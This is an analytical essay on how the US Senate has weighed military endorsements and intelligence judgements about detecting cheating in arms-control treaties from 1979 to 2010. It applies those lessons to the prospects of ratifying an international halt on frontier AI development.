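The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories probably did the treaty more harm than Schlesinger did. Biden's list, dated 20 September, named all three as supporters. On 7 October they told the Armed Services Committee that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee the stewardship programme would succeed. Paul Robinson of Sandia added that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it stopped testing entirely while others tested up to the limit of detection. When Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, pressed them, they said they supported the treaty, provided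 Congress funded stewardship fully and the Senate adopted the safeguards. They repeated this in a joint statement the next day, but opponents were already quoting their doubts on the Senate floor. The directors may simply have answered as scientists do when asked for certainty. They may also have seen that the treaty was going to lose.

The intelligence agencies entered the debate on 3 October, when the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to be sure that Moscow was complying. These small explosions are easily confused with earthquakes or with the permitted experiments that Russia carried out at Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic test site. Clinton answered the next day that such tests were hard to detect with or without a treaty, and that this treaty would add 321 monitoring stations and a right to request inspections. Shelton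 and Cohen told senators that any tests small enough to escape notice would not be militarily significant. The Pentagon's position was compatible with the CIA's conclusion, which concerned detection rather than military consequences. But a senator who wanted to vote no could still cite the CIA, and Lott said afterwards that thoughtful colleagues had found the treaty unverifiable.

The White House soon realised that it would lose and asked for a delay. Lott wanted Clinton to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency, but Clinton refused. The Senate voted on 13 October. Four Republicans and 44 Democrats voted in favour, 50 Republicans and one independent voted against, and Robert Byrd, a Democrat, voted "present". The treaty was 19 votes short.

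### What the 1999 vote can separate

The defeat does not refute the veto theory, which claims only that the chiefs' support is necessary. The sequence of events helps explain why their support persuaded so few people.

Kyl had his 42 votes before any of the October hearings, so neither the laboratory directors' testimony nor the newspaper report about the CIA created the group that blocked the treaty. However, members of that group may have heard similar doubts earlier in classified briefings. The chiefs had been on record in support of the treaty since February, but at least 42 senators had still decided to vote no.

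But Kyl's campaign is evidence against the view that only party matters. If Republicans were always going to vote against Clinton, Kyl didn't need to spend months preparing briefing books and arranging calls from former officials. He seems to have believed that credentials would persuade his colleagues. The people he recruited had Republican credentials and were mostly retired, and they were arguing against a serving chairman appointed by a Democratic president. On this reading, senators did listen to defence experts in 1999, but chose which ones to believe partly by party.

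One episode shows party discipline separately from opinions about testing. The day before the vote, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, signed a letter saying they preferred to postpone it. To bring up the treaty, Lott had to win a procedural motion by simple majority. If five of those 24 Republicans had joined the Democrats, the motion would have failed and the vote on the treaty would have been postponed. The motion passed by 55 votes to 45, and the roll call published by GovInfo shows that no Republican voted against it. Even the four Republicans who supported the treaty voted to bring it up, although it was certain to be defeated. John Warner, who had organised the letter on the Republican side, explained that senators should not be put in the position of challenging their leader. However, the motion was about who controls the Senate's schedule, and a senator might follow his leader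 on that and still decide for himself about nuclear testing.

The final vote is much harder to interpret, and both sides had an interest in how people read it. Clinton called it partisan politics of the worst kind. An opponent of the treaty wrote in the Los Angeles Times (1999) that nobody had appealed to party loyalty and that senators had rejected a bad treaty on the facts. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* also blamed partisanship, along with miscalculations by the treaty's supporters and Clinton's failure to run a sustained campaign for it.

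More evidence of the same kind would not settle this, because roll calls cannot separate hawkishness from partisanship. In their formal model of ratification, Kreps and colleagues describe senators by how hawkish they are and how much they gain from denying the president a victory. For any moderately hawkish senator with a partisan motive, the model contains a more hawkish senator without one who always votes the same way. Private papers might distinguish the two, as might a case in which the same senator faced similar treaties from presidents of different parties.

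*An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) comes close to that second test by comparing the test ban with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Both treaties came to a vote under Clinton and a Republican Senate, and the chiefs supported both, so neither their endorsement nor simple hostility to Clinton can explain why one passed and the other failed. Bower argues that a treaty succeeds when the president consistently leads a coalition for it in the Senate. Clinton's aides had worked harder on the chemical weapons treaty and had accepted more than twenty conditions to satisfy sceptics.

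The paired cases still differ in one large way. The first President Bush's administration signed the chemical weapons treaty in January 1993, so Republican senators were voting on an agreement from their own party. Even then they split almost evenly. Lott voted for it, and conservatives reacted so fiercely that he told Democrats he would never put himself through that again.

### Republican votes across treaties

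Kreps and colleagues compiled how each party voted on the main US–Soviet and US–Russian arms treaties since 1945, and on a few wider agreements. The table below shows some of these votes. The percentages count only senators who voted.

| Treaty | President who signed | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 | 76% |
| Non-Proliferation | Johnson (Democrat) | 83–15 | 80% |
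| Anti-Ballistic Missile | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 | 98% |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 | 91% |
| START I | G. H. W. Bush (Republican) | 93–6 | 88% |
| START II | G. H. W. Bush (Republican) | 87–4 | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty | G. W. Bush (Republican) | unanimous | 100% |
| New START | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 | 32% |

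For the treaties in the full list that Republican presidents signed, support never fell below 88 per cent among Republicans or 96 per cent among Democrats. Democrats have voted for nearly every treaty, whichever party's president signed it. Most of the variation in support comes from Republicans voting on treaties that Democratic presidents signed.

The chiefs endorsed the treaties of 1963, 1999 and 2010, all signed by Democrats, and Republican support was 76 per cent, then 7, then 32. Their endorsement was constant, so it can't account for a swing of that size. It could still have kept support from being even lower. Without Mullen's testimony in 2010, the 32 per cent might have been 10, and New START needed the Republican votes it got. The table includes no treaty that the chiefs opposed, so it can't show how much their opposition would have reduced support.

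START II helps to separate the effect of who signs a treaty from the effect of who asks the Senate to approve it. Bush signed it in the last weeks of his term, and the Senate voted on it in 1996, when Clinton was president, with 91 per cent of Republicans voting yes. Three years later, with Clinton still president and Republicans still in the majority, 7 per cent of Republicans voted for the test ban. Republican senators were evidently willing to approve a treaty under Clinton, at least when a Republican had negotiated it.

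This pattern could have causes other than party loyalty. Republican presidents may have negotiated treaties that Republican senators liked better, with less ambitious limits or easier exits. START II reduced weapons the country could spare after the Cold War, while the test ban was permanent and required confidence in an unfinished stewardship programme. Also, only five of the treaties in the full list that Democrats signed reached a vote, and those votes were spread over nearly half a century in which the parties moved apart on almost everything. The pattern is therefore more useful for predicting votes than for explaining them. A Democratic president who sent the Senate a treaty to halt frontier AI should expect only a minority of Republicans to vote for it, even if every chief testified in favour.

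### The Law of the Sea Convention

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea does not fit either theory well. Admirals and presidents from both parties have supported it, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

The convention dates from 1982 and sets rules for territorial waters, passage through straits, and mining on the deep seabed. The Navy wants the convention's guarantees of free passage. President Reagan refused to sign because of the mining rules. A 1994 agreement revised them, and President Clinton sent the package to the Senate that October. George W. Bush's administration supported it, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved it unanimously in 2004 and by 17 votes to 4 in 2007. Neither the Republican majority leader in 2004 nor the Democratic one in 2007 brought it to the floor.

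The largest display of military support came in 2012, under Obama. General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified for the convention in May. In June six four-star officers appeared together before the committee to recommend it, including the vice chairman, the head of the Navy and the commander of US forces in the Pacific. By mid-July, 34 Republican senators had declared they would vote no, exactly enough to defeat it.

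Military endorsement clearly failed here, though the opponents mostly granted that the Navy liked the convention. They objected that an international body would collect royalties from American companies and have authority over American activity on the seabed, and an admiral has no special standing on either question. Officers persuade best when the doubt is about military risk. An AI halt would raise doubts about both military risk and sovereignty. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with its governing council and its inspections of private data centres, would invite the sort of sovereignty complaint that the six officers could not answer.

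The case also counts against a purely partisan explanation. Bush wanted the convention, but his own party's senators did not follow him. A determined minority was enough to make the treaty not worth a majority leader's time.

### Who chooses the officials

This view also holds that military officials are less independent of the president than they appear. The Senate has some check because it must confirm new members of the Joint Chiefs, but it can only confirm people the president has picked.

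The Trump administration has shown how readily a president can remove senior officers. In February 2025 Trump fired General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, 16 months into a four-year term. According to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*, the only reason Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Fox News was that the president should be able to pick his adviser and Brown was "not the right man for the moment". Trump replaced him with General Dan Caine. On the same day Hegseth removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the Navy, without explanation, along with the Air Force's second-ranking officer.

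General Randy George, the Army chief of staff, left the post in April 2026, more than a year before his term would normally have ended. The Pentagon gave no reason. According to WTOP's *Hegseth asks the Army's top uniformed officer to step down* (2026), the general who became acting chief, Christopher LaNeve, had been Hegseth's top military aide until the previous autumn. TRT World's *Here's how Pete Hegseth sent a seismic shock across US military* reported that the Pentagon's spokesman described LaNeve as "completely trusted by Secretary Hegseth". A senator from the other party might give LaNeve's testimony less weight for that reason.

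Trump and Hegseth had fired or pushed out more than two dozen military leaders by the end of September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026). Hegseth had also ordered the services to cut a fifth of their roughly 800 posts for generals and admirals by 1 January. In late October he dismissed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, who ran strategy, plans and policy for the Joint Chiefs. Sylvia's predecessor had been forced out about a year earlier after months of reported clashes with Hegseth (Cook, 2026, *Hegseth fires top military planner*). Sylvia's office would probably have done much of the Joint Staff's work on any treaty.

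The Pentagon did give a reason for Sylvia's removal, accusing him of severe misconduct and saying he was under investigation for leaking classified information, according to El Cronista's *The 'Pentagon purge' explained*. For the other removals, El Cronista lists three explanations that officials have given to reporters but the Pentagon has not confirmed: some officers had disagreed with Hegseth over matters such as the use of troops in American cities, others had worked on diversity programmes, and others seemed close to Mark Milley, a former chairman whom Trump dislikes.

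Hegseth calls the cuts accountability. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, said trimming a top-heavy force might have some validity, but he wanted to see the reasoning first. Critics think the cuts do much more harm than the loss of experience. In The New Republic's *Hegseth's Army Purges Have Undermined Military Leadership on Iran*, Representative Pat Ryan, a Democrat and former Army intelligence officer, says the dismissals are destroying the sense that the military is apolitical and swears its oath to the Constitution.

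None of the reported dismissals followed testimony about a treaty, and a president is entitled to advisers he trusts. But Section 151 also allows the chairman to tell Congress what he thinks, and an officer who has watched colleagues lose their jobs over disagreements has a reason to use that right sparingly. If he endorses a treaty, senators can't tell whether he believes in it or wants to keep his job. A refusal to endorse it would be much stronger evidence of his view than it used to be, because he would be risking dismissal.

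The most relevant intelligence dismissal is that of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, who directed the Defense Intelligence Agency. TRT World, relaying CBS News, reports that he lost the post after a preliminary assessment suggested that American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities had a limited effect, while Trump had publicly claimed a much greater one. This sequence does not prove that the assessment led to his dismissal. Still, the assessment resembled what the agencies would produce for a treaty, since it judged from incomplete evidence what remained of a foreign country's programme, and its conclusion was unwelcome to the president. Analysts estimating whether China was obeying an AI halt would probably remember what happened to Kruse.

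### Jay Clayton's two jobs

On 4 October 2026 Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" in the White House. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and the Senate confirmed him as intelligence director in July. He leads the force with three other officials, including Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Trump's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the force is responsible for ensuring that America continues to lead the world in AI, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the report is due around the beginning of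 February 2027.

In a CNBC interview in September, Clayton had already rejected calls for a pause because other countries would keep developing AI. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said, as quoted in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

If a president signed a halt while Clayton held both posts, Clayton would be responsible both for the National Intelligence Estimate on monitoring it and for keeping the United States ahead in the AI development it prohibited. He would not write the estimate himself, and agencies could record dissents. His objection in September was also about strategy, and he made no claim about what American satellites or informants could detect. But the estimate would probably be classified, and Clayton would summarise it in public. Senators on both sides would have grounds to ask which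 role he was speaking in.

The arrangement also doesn't commit Clayton to his current opinion, since he works for the president in both roles. If Trump wanted a halt, Clayton would have to defend it or leave, and the view that endorsement follows power predicts that he would defend it.

### What survey experiments show

Experiments can test how ordinary people respond when military leaders take different positions, whereas historical cases can't show what would have happened if the generals had testified the other way. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) surveyed about 5,500 Americans about using force abroad and randomly varied what they told respondents about senior military leaders' opinion. Because of this randomization, differences in the answers can be attributed to the military's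 opinion.

Support for an operation fell by about 7 percentage points when respondents learned that military leaders opposed it, and rose by about 3 when they learned that the leaders favoured it. Both effects are modest, and approval may have had the smaller one because people assume that generals will back an operation the president wants.

If the same imbalance applied to treaties, it would fit the veto theory fairly well. Endorsements would seem to have almost no effect, as in 1999, while open opposition from the serving chiefs could still do damage. But the experiment was about sending troops, and the public may well expect generals to favour military operations and dislike treaties that restrict weapons. If so, a general's support for a treaty would be more surprising than opposition and might have a larger effect. An experiment on an arms treaty could test this, ideally one that also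 told respondents which president had appointed the general.

A bigger problem is that public opinion on arms control has little effect on senators. Between 70 and 80 per cent of Americans favoured the test ban in 1999, but their support made almost no difference. Senators could safely ignore it because few voters follow arms control. Shortly before the New START vote in December 2010, a Pew survey cited by Kreps and colleagues found that 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. A 3-point shift in opinion among such inattentive voters puts no pressure on a senator who will not face re-election for four years.

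Senators also get their information differently from the public. Saunders (2015), in *War and the Inner Circle*, argues that the public knows little about foreign policy and takes its cues from elites, such as legislators and military leaders, so presidents bargain directly with those elites and treat the public as secondary. She adds that elites also take cues from one another, because many of them lack knowledge or want political cover. A senator with no background in nuclear weapons might rely on a general for either reason. If the senator only wants cover, the general may change his vote without changing his opinion, by making it safe to vote the way he already preferred, and surveys of the public cannot measure that effect.

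### When a loyal official's endorsement might count

Endorsements from the current chiefs and intelligence director might have some value for a treaty signed by a hawkish president, though the dismissals seem to imply that they would be worthless.

In Kreps and colleagues' model, senators worry that a dovish president might want to cut weapons even when the other side can't be trusted. A hawk would not accept cuts in dangerous conditions, so senators can infer from his signature alone that the deal is reasonably safe. Expert endorsements then add nothing, whether or not the experts are independent. If Trump signed a halt after years of promising to win the AI race, Republican senators would learn more from his change of mind than from anything Caine or Clayton said afterwards.

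Real senators may need more than the senators in the model do. They would have to explain the reversal to voters who had heard for years that slowing down meant losing to China, and an officer whom Trump's supporters trust could help. Those voters might well believe a general Trump had chosen over one he had fired, since they would not be looking for independence.

Past votes also favour a Republican president. Every arms treaty in the list that a Republican signed won at least 96 per cent of Democratic votes. If that held for AI, a Republican president would need to reassure only his own party, which loyal officials are well suited to do. It might not hold, because Democrats distrust Trump more than they distrusted the presidents who signed those treaties, and Democrats such as Ryan already say that the administration has politicised the military.

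A Democratic president would have the opposite problem, because the Republicans who doubted her would discount officers she had appointed. The model assumes an endorser who would never accept a treaty in dangerous conditions. His approval is informative even if everybody knows the president gave him something in return, because he would have demanded more for a bad deal. By that reasoning, a general chosen by Trump and still in office would be very persuasive in supporting a Democrat's treaty. Officers whose fixed terms span a change of president have sometimes been able to play this role. But the next president would have to keep him, and Trump's removal of Brown has made it easier for a successor to replace officers with her own choices.

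## What the intelligence agencies have told the Senate about detecting cheating

A senator who discounts a general's endorsement because the president chose him can still ask the intelligence agencies the narrower question of whether the United States would find out if the other side cheated. The agencies have never been able to promise that it would. In four treaty debates between 1979 and 2010, senators heard that some violations could go undetected. The Senate approved three of the four treaties, including the one the agencies were least confident they could monitor.

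### What "adequate" and "effective" meant

No country can verify a treaty completely, so officials need a standard for how much doubt to accept. In the 1970s, according to the Congressional Research Service, US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. The amount of undetected cheating they could tolerate depended partly on how fast the United States could react. For example, a secret Soviet deployment that would take five years to counter had to be detected much earlier than one that would take a year.

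Officials in the Reagan administration thought this was too lax. They believed the Soviet Union would break treaty provisions even when it gained nothing militarily, and that letting it do so would harm the United States politically. They meant their standard of "effective verification" to cover these smaller violations too.

In testimony, the two standards were much the same. Paul Nitze, a negotiator and adviser to Reagan, told senators in 1988 that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He meant that the Soviets could not keep a "militarily meaningful" force for long without the United States seeing some sign of it. An official defending an "adequately verifiable" treaty ten years earlier could have made the same claim.

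Both standards require a judgement about military significance, which intelligence analysts are not responsible for making. Both also assume that the United States would respond to cheating it detected, which many analysts of the 1970s and 1980s doubted. They expected the country to lack either the weapons or the will to respond, in which case good satellites would not make a treaty safe. A critic of SALT II argued in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* that collecting evidence was less difficult than analysis and enforcement, which were the "real problems".

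### SALT II and the lost listening posts

SALT II limited the number of long-range missiles and bombers and restricted changes to the missiles. The United States could count silos and submarines by satellite, but to learn what a missile could do, it also needed to intercept telemetry, the engineering data a missile radios to the ground during flight tests. Analysts can use telemetry to work out, for example, how many warheads a missile could carry.

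Only months before Carter signed the treaty in June 1979, the Iranian revolution had closed American listening posts near the Soviet border that were well placed to pick up the telemetry. The treaty's wording added another difficulty. It banned deliberately denying telemetry when that would impede verification, but it did not specify which data verification required, so the country conducting a test could decide for itself what to send in code.

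The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published the public version of the Senate's review, *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States*, in October 1979. It found that the United States could monitor most of the numerical limits with "high or high-moderate confidence". Limits on the quality of weapons were much harder to monitor, though the United States could do so for most of them with high to moderate confidence. Confidence was low for some provisions, which the committee did not name publicly. The committee warned in a footnote that these ratings described uncertainty in the monitoring, not the military significance of that uncertainty.

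The committee wrote in its published findings that some components of the reconnaissance system were "fragile" and needed back-up, and that the treaty did not specify which collection systems counted as national technical means. The findings did not mention Iran or telemetry.

The committee was also frank about earlier mistakes. Under SALT I, the Soviets had fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into a slightly enlarged silo built for the SS-11, getting around a safeguard the Americans thought they had secured. A Soviet submarine missile also turned out to have a longer range than expected, which weakened the American case for having conceded Moscow a larger submarine fleet. In both cases, analysts had failed to foresee what Soviet engineers would do within the rules or at their edges. Neither case involved a missile hidden from satellites. To prevent a repeat, the committee wanted to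 brief outside experts on roughly what the Soviets probably knew about American methods, then have them invent ways of cheating.

The committee expected the Soviets to exploit every ambiguity in the new treaty and to continue nearly all their concealment. It still concluded that SALT II improved American monitoring, because without a treaty the Soviets could conceal as much as they liked. The Carter administration replied in the White House's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) that the findings "speak for themselves" and justified its view that the treaty was adequately verifiable, though the committee had not reached that conclusion.

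In *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (Garn, 1979), Jake Garn of Utah, a Republican member of the committee, had already accused the government of withholding information about Soviet violations. The committee's findings partly supported him. In some cases, intelligence about possible Soviet violations of SALT I had for a time not reached executive branch officials who needed it. The heads of the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency assured the committee that they understood their duty to keep it informed about SALT II.

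Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. The Senate never voted on it, so nobody can say whether the admitted gaps would have defeated it.

### Hidden missiles and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is in one respect easier to monitor than a numerical limit, because any missile seen after the deadline is a violation. But the main Soviet weapon, the SS-20, had a mobile launcher, and spare missiles could be stored in any large shed. The agencies had to judge whether the Soviets had declared all their missiles.

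Weeks before the signing, the House Intelligence Committee published the results of a three-year study, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*. The gaps it listed in American surveillance included the large stocks of undeployed missiles that the treaty would cover. Senator Jesse Helms then pointed out that the Soviets had declared 650 SS-20s, although unclassified estimates had for years put the force close to or above 1,000 (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Helms argued that Moscow was already in violation if the estimates were right. If they were wrong, Western analysts had overcounted by about half, which was also a reason for concern.

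Helms was disputing a White House official who had defended the treaty by saying that cheating would give the Soviets no militarily significant advantage. The official had a reasonable case, since Soviet long-range missiles could reach the same European targets as hidden SS-20s. Hiding a weapon also makes it less useful, because its owner cannot openly test it or train crews with it and may lose confidence that it will work.

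The CIA may have helped defend the treaty as well as supplying the numbers. In February 1988 its staff sent the director background for a hearing, released as *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988). The covering note describes the "line of attack" on the treaty taken by General Bernard Rogers, a former NATO commander, along with responses to it. Rogers had objected in print on strategic grounds, arguing that NATO needed nuclear weapons in Europe that could reach targets deep inside the Soviet Union. The CIA staff may only have been preparing the director for hostile questions, but if he used the responses, he would have been defending the treaty.

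To address the gaps, the administration relied mainly on inspections on Soviet territory, which no earlier US–Soviet arms treaty had allowed on this scale. In a talk published by the National Academies, an official of the American inspection agency said its teams visited 133 Soviet facilities in the first 60 days to check the declared inventory. Inspectors also watched missiles being destroyed and kept a permanent post outside a Soviet assembly plant.

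Before inspections under the INF Treaty could begin, the American and Soviet governments disagreed over what the inspectors could do. David Boren, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and William Cohen, its senior Republican, left a closed meeting dissatisfied with the administration's assurances. They said they would ask Senate leaders to postpone the floor debate, although that might leave Reagan without a ratified treaty at his Moscow summit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble*.

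Committee members also pressed for better satellites. Inspectors could visit only the sites the treaty covered, so satellites would have to find a missile hidden anywhere else. On 17 February, the CIA's deputy director gave the committee a statement on monitoring resources, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). The agency released only part of it in 2012. Once the two governments had settled the inspection dispute, the Senate approved the treaty almost unanimously, just before the summit.

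The violation that eventually helped end the treaty was a new cruise missile, not a hidden SS-20. By 2016 the United States was publicly reporting that Russia had developed a banned ground-launched missile, the 9M729, and it later said Russia had deployed several battalions of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. American intelligence found the missile, but that did not stop Russia from deploying it, much as the critics of SALT II would have predicted.

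### Poor confidence in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1994 report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, drew on a National Intelligence Estimate in which analysts reported "poor confidence" in their ability to monitor the most demanding parts of the convention. They expected little improvement for several years. Their confidence was poor because too many chemical plants around the world fell under the convention, most of those plants had legitimate commercial uses, and most prohibited activity was easy to hide or disguise.

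The government's arms control agency largely agreed, but said that a country could not easily hide a programme as large as the Soviet Union's had been. This did not reassure the committee, because the Soviet stockpile had been at least 40,000 tons and most plausible cheating would involve making no more than 100 to 1,000 tons a year. A country that only wanted to fight its neighbours might need 100 tons or less, and a single ton could have serious political or military consequences in the hands of terrorists. The easiest significant violation was to keep old weapons undeclared in a small, ordinary-looking building.

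The convention lets a country demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the host may delay the inspectors and restrict what they see, which limits how much inspections can help. The United States had proposed most of these rules to protect its own military and commercial secrets, accepting weaker monitoring of other countries in return for less intrusion at home.

Experts disagreed about how much such inspections would find, even with the recent example of Iraq after the Gulf War. Karen Jansen, an American officer who had led a UN inspection team there, argued that trained inspectors could tell when something was wrong. Her colleagues had found machinery for making chemical bomb casings in a sugar factory in Mosul. The estimate concluded from the same inspections that even visits far more intrusive than the convention allowed might miss what a determined government wanted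 to hide. It also expressed doubt that anyone would ever get an accurate count of Iraq's chemical munitions.

The committee accepted most of this pessimism. It thought some countries would probably join the convention and keep chemical weapons anyway. It also told the Senate not to overlook the "distinct possibility" that Russia, which had the largest stockpile, intended to cheat.

James Woolsey, the director of central intelligence, nevertheless told the Foreign Relations Committee in June 1994 that the convention would help his agencies. They had to look for foreign chemical weapons programmes with or without a treaty, he said, and the convention's declarations and inspections would give them a new tool. Analysts had judged in the estimate how likely they were to catch a violator, while Woolsey was comparing what they would know under the convention with what they would know without it.

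Two members of the committee drew opposite conclusions from this difference. In views attached to the report, John Kerry, a Democrat, wrote that the agencies' low confidence must not be "the predominant basis" for the Senate's decision, because the convention would leave the agencies better informed. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, thought the same evidence showed that "we can verify compliance on the part of those who want to comply". He considered the report balanced and voted for it, but urged the Senate to reject the convention.

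The argument was much the same in April 1997. George Tenet, the acting director of central intelligence, told the committee that inspections and exchanged data would help an intelligence professional. A speaker in the debate recorded in *Chemical Weapons Convention* agreed with Tenet but denied that this settled the matter, which he argued depended partly on whether the government could tell if countries were keeping the rules. The Senate approved the convention that month with seven more votes than it needed.

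### Counting warheads under New START

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Under the 1991 START treaty, each type of missile had counted as carrying a set number of warheads, so each side could do much of the checking by counting missiles in satellite images. New START counted the warheads actually loaded on each missile, which satellite images can't show, so inspectors had to go to a base, choose a missile and count its warheads.

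The agencies finished their estimate in June 2010. The Senate Intelligence Committee held a hearing on it in July and then sent them more than 70 written questions. *The New START Treaty (Treaty Doc. 111-5)* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 2010), the notice for another closed hearing that month, lists the agencies' witnesses only as "Intelligence Community Officials". The public therefore learned about the classified estimate mostly from the two leaders of the Intelligence Committee, who disagreed about the treaty.

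The vice chairman, Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican, said the United States could not reliably verify the warhead limit. Bond (2010), in *New START Treaty*, pointed out that ten warhead inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3 per cent of the Russian force. If inspectors found more warheads on a missile than Russia had declared, that would show the declaration was false, but not that Russia's total exceeded the limit of 1,550.

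Bond was right about the total, but a small sample can still deter cheating. If Russia had misdeclared a tenth of its missiles, ten inspections a year, each of one randomly chosen missile, would have had about a 65 per cent chance of exposing at least one false declaration within a year and about a 96 per cent chance within three years. A few false declarations would have been much harder to find.

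He also worried that Russia could prepare to cheat without breaking the rules. It could test a missile with six warheads, deploy it with one and store the other five nearby. It could then exceed the limit quickly, perhaps before the United States noticed. Outside critics objected to how much of START's monitoring system had been dropped. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists START's monitoring provisions and finds that only two survived relatively intact: the reliance on national technical means and the commission for compliance disputes.

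Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the committee, thought the agencies could monitor the treaty effectively. Feinstein (2010), in *New START Treaty*, answered several criticisms by explaining why the old measures were no longer necessary. Analysts had needed telemetry to work out how many warheads a missile could carry, but the new treaty counted the warheads actually on board. Annual inspections fell from 28 to 18, but there were half as many Russian sites to inspect as in 1991, and each main inspection covered more. She did not find Bond's fear of a sudden build-up credible, because Russian forces had been shrinking for a decade and were at or near the limits.

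Feinstein also quoted James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, who had made Woolsey's 1994 comparison more bluntly: "We're better off with it." Bond accepted that the agencies would learn more with the treaty than without it, but he thought the gain could be small in some important respects and that a more modest agreement could have provided it.

Sources told The Washington Times (2010) that the estimate called for more investment in satellites and other overhead surveillance. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association replied that it was no surprise that the agencies listed resources they wanted, and that the request did not affect the finding that the treaty was effectively verifiable. The Senate approved New START in December 2010.

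New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year without verification, and the United States apparently did not reply in time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Budget cuts at the State Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the nuclear weapons agency's nonproliferation office have also reduced U.S. capacity to carry out a new agreement. Officials judging a future treaty, including one on AI, may therefore have less recent experience of this work than officials did in 2010.

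### Which gaps senators tolerated

The agencies' confidence in detecting cheating did not determine how SALT II or the Chemical Weapons Convention fared in the Senate. The agencies could monitor most of SALT II fairly well, but it never reached a Senate vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention was approved with 74 votes, even though the agencies had little confidence that they could detect most violations.

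The value of an undetected violation explains more. A few hidden SS-20s would have added little to the threat the Soviet Union already posed to Europe. In 2010 the State Department judged that Russian cheating would have "little if any effect" on the ability of US forces to retaliate, and that even large-scale cheating would leave American submarines and bombers unaffected. The Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions. Rumsfeld told senators none were necessary because neither side had a reason to evade limits it had already planned to meet.

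By contrast, when the Senate considered the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, the CIA could not be sure of identifying small Russian explosions, and opponents thought such tests could be very valuable. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* had warned that if Soviet tests went undetected, only Moscow would be modernising its arsenal.

But the Chemical Weapons Convention does not fit the pattern as it stands. The Senate approved it even though the committee said a small violation could matter a great deal. I think this is because of what the United States gave up.

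President George H. W. Bush decided in 1991 to rely on conventional forces to deter chemical attacks, and General Shalikashvili told senators in 1994 that the Gulf War had shown this could work. Rejecting the Chemical Weapons Convention would not have removed any foreign chemical weapons, and most senators saw little military use in keeping American ones. Wallop wanted to keep a small chemical arsenal as a deterrent, so he had more to lose if other countries cheated, and he opposed the convention. In 1999, by contrast, opponents of the nuclear test ban thought the United States needed the tests it would be giving up.

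On this reading, senators will accept weak monitoring when a treaty requires the United States to give up little. That would make an AI halt harder to ratify, because the country would have to stop work that its government regards as a source of military and economic strength. Supporters could borrow Woolsey's argument, since the agencies will have to watch Chinese AI development with or without a treaty. But his argument was persuasive partly because the United States had already decided to do without chemical weapons. For a halt, senators would also want to know what a rival could gain from one successful hidden training run.

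A handful of treaties can't establish a rule, and the military significance of cheating has been disputed each time. In 1999 the Pentagon failed to persuade most Republicans that undetectable tests would not matter. In 2010 Bond asked what the treaty was worth if no amount of Russian cheating would be militarily significant.

### Whether the intelligence changed any votes

A more sceptical view is that senators decide first and then pick the intelligence that suits them. Kerry and Wallop had the same estimate, as did Feinstein and Bond, and in each pair the Democrat supported the treaty and the Republican opposed it. Each side could also choose its own test. Supporters asked whether the country would know more with the treaty than without it, while opponents asked whether the country could verify compliance with the limits. An honest analyst could answer yes to the first question and no to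 the second, so both sides could cite the same analyst.

Jon Kyl's record supports the same conclusion. In November 2009 he warned that the expiry of START would cost the United States a significant source of information about Russian forces. A year later he voted against New START, although it restored inspections and data exchanges. He may have thought the new provisions were too weak, but his concern about losing information did not lead him to support the treaty.

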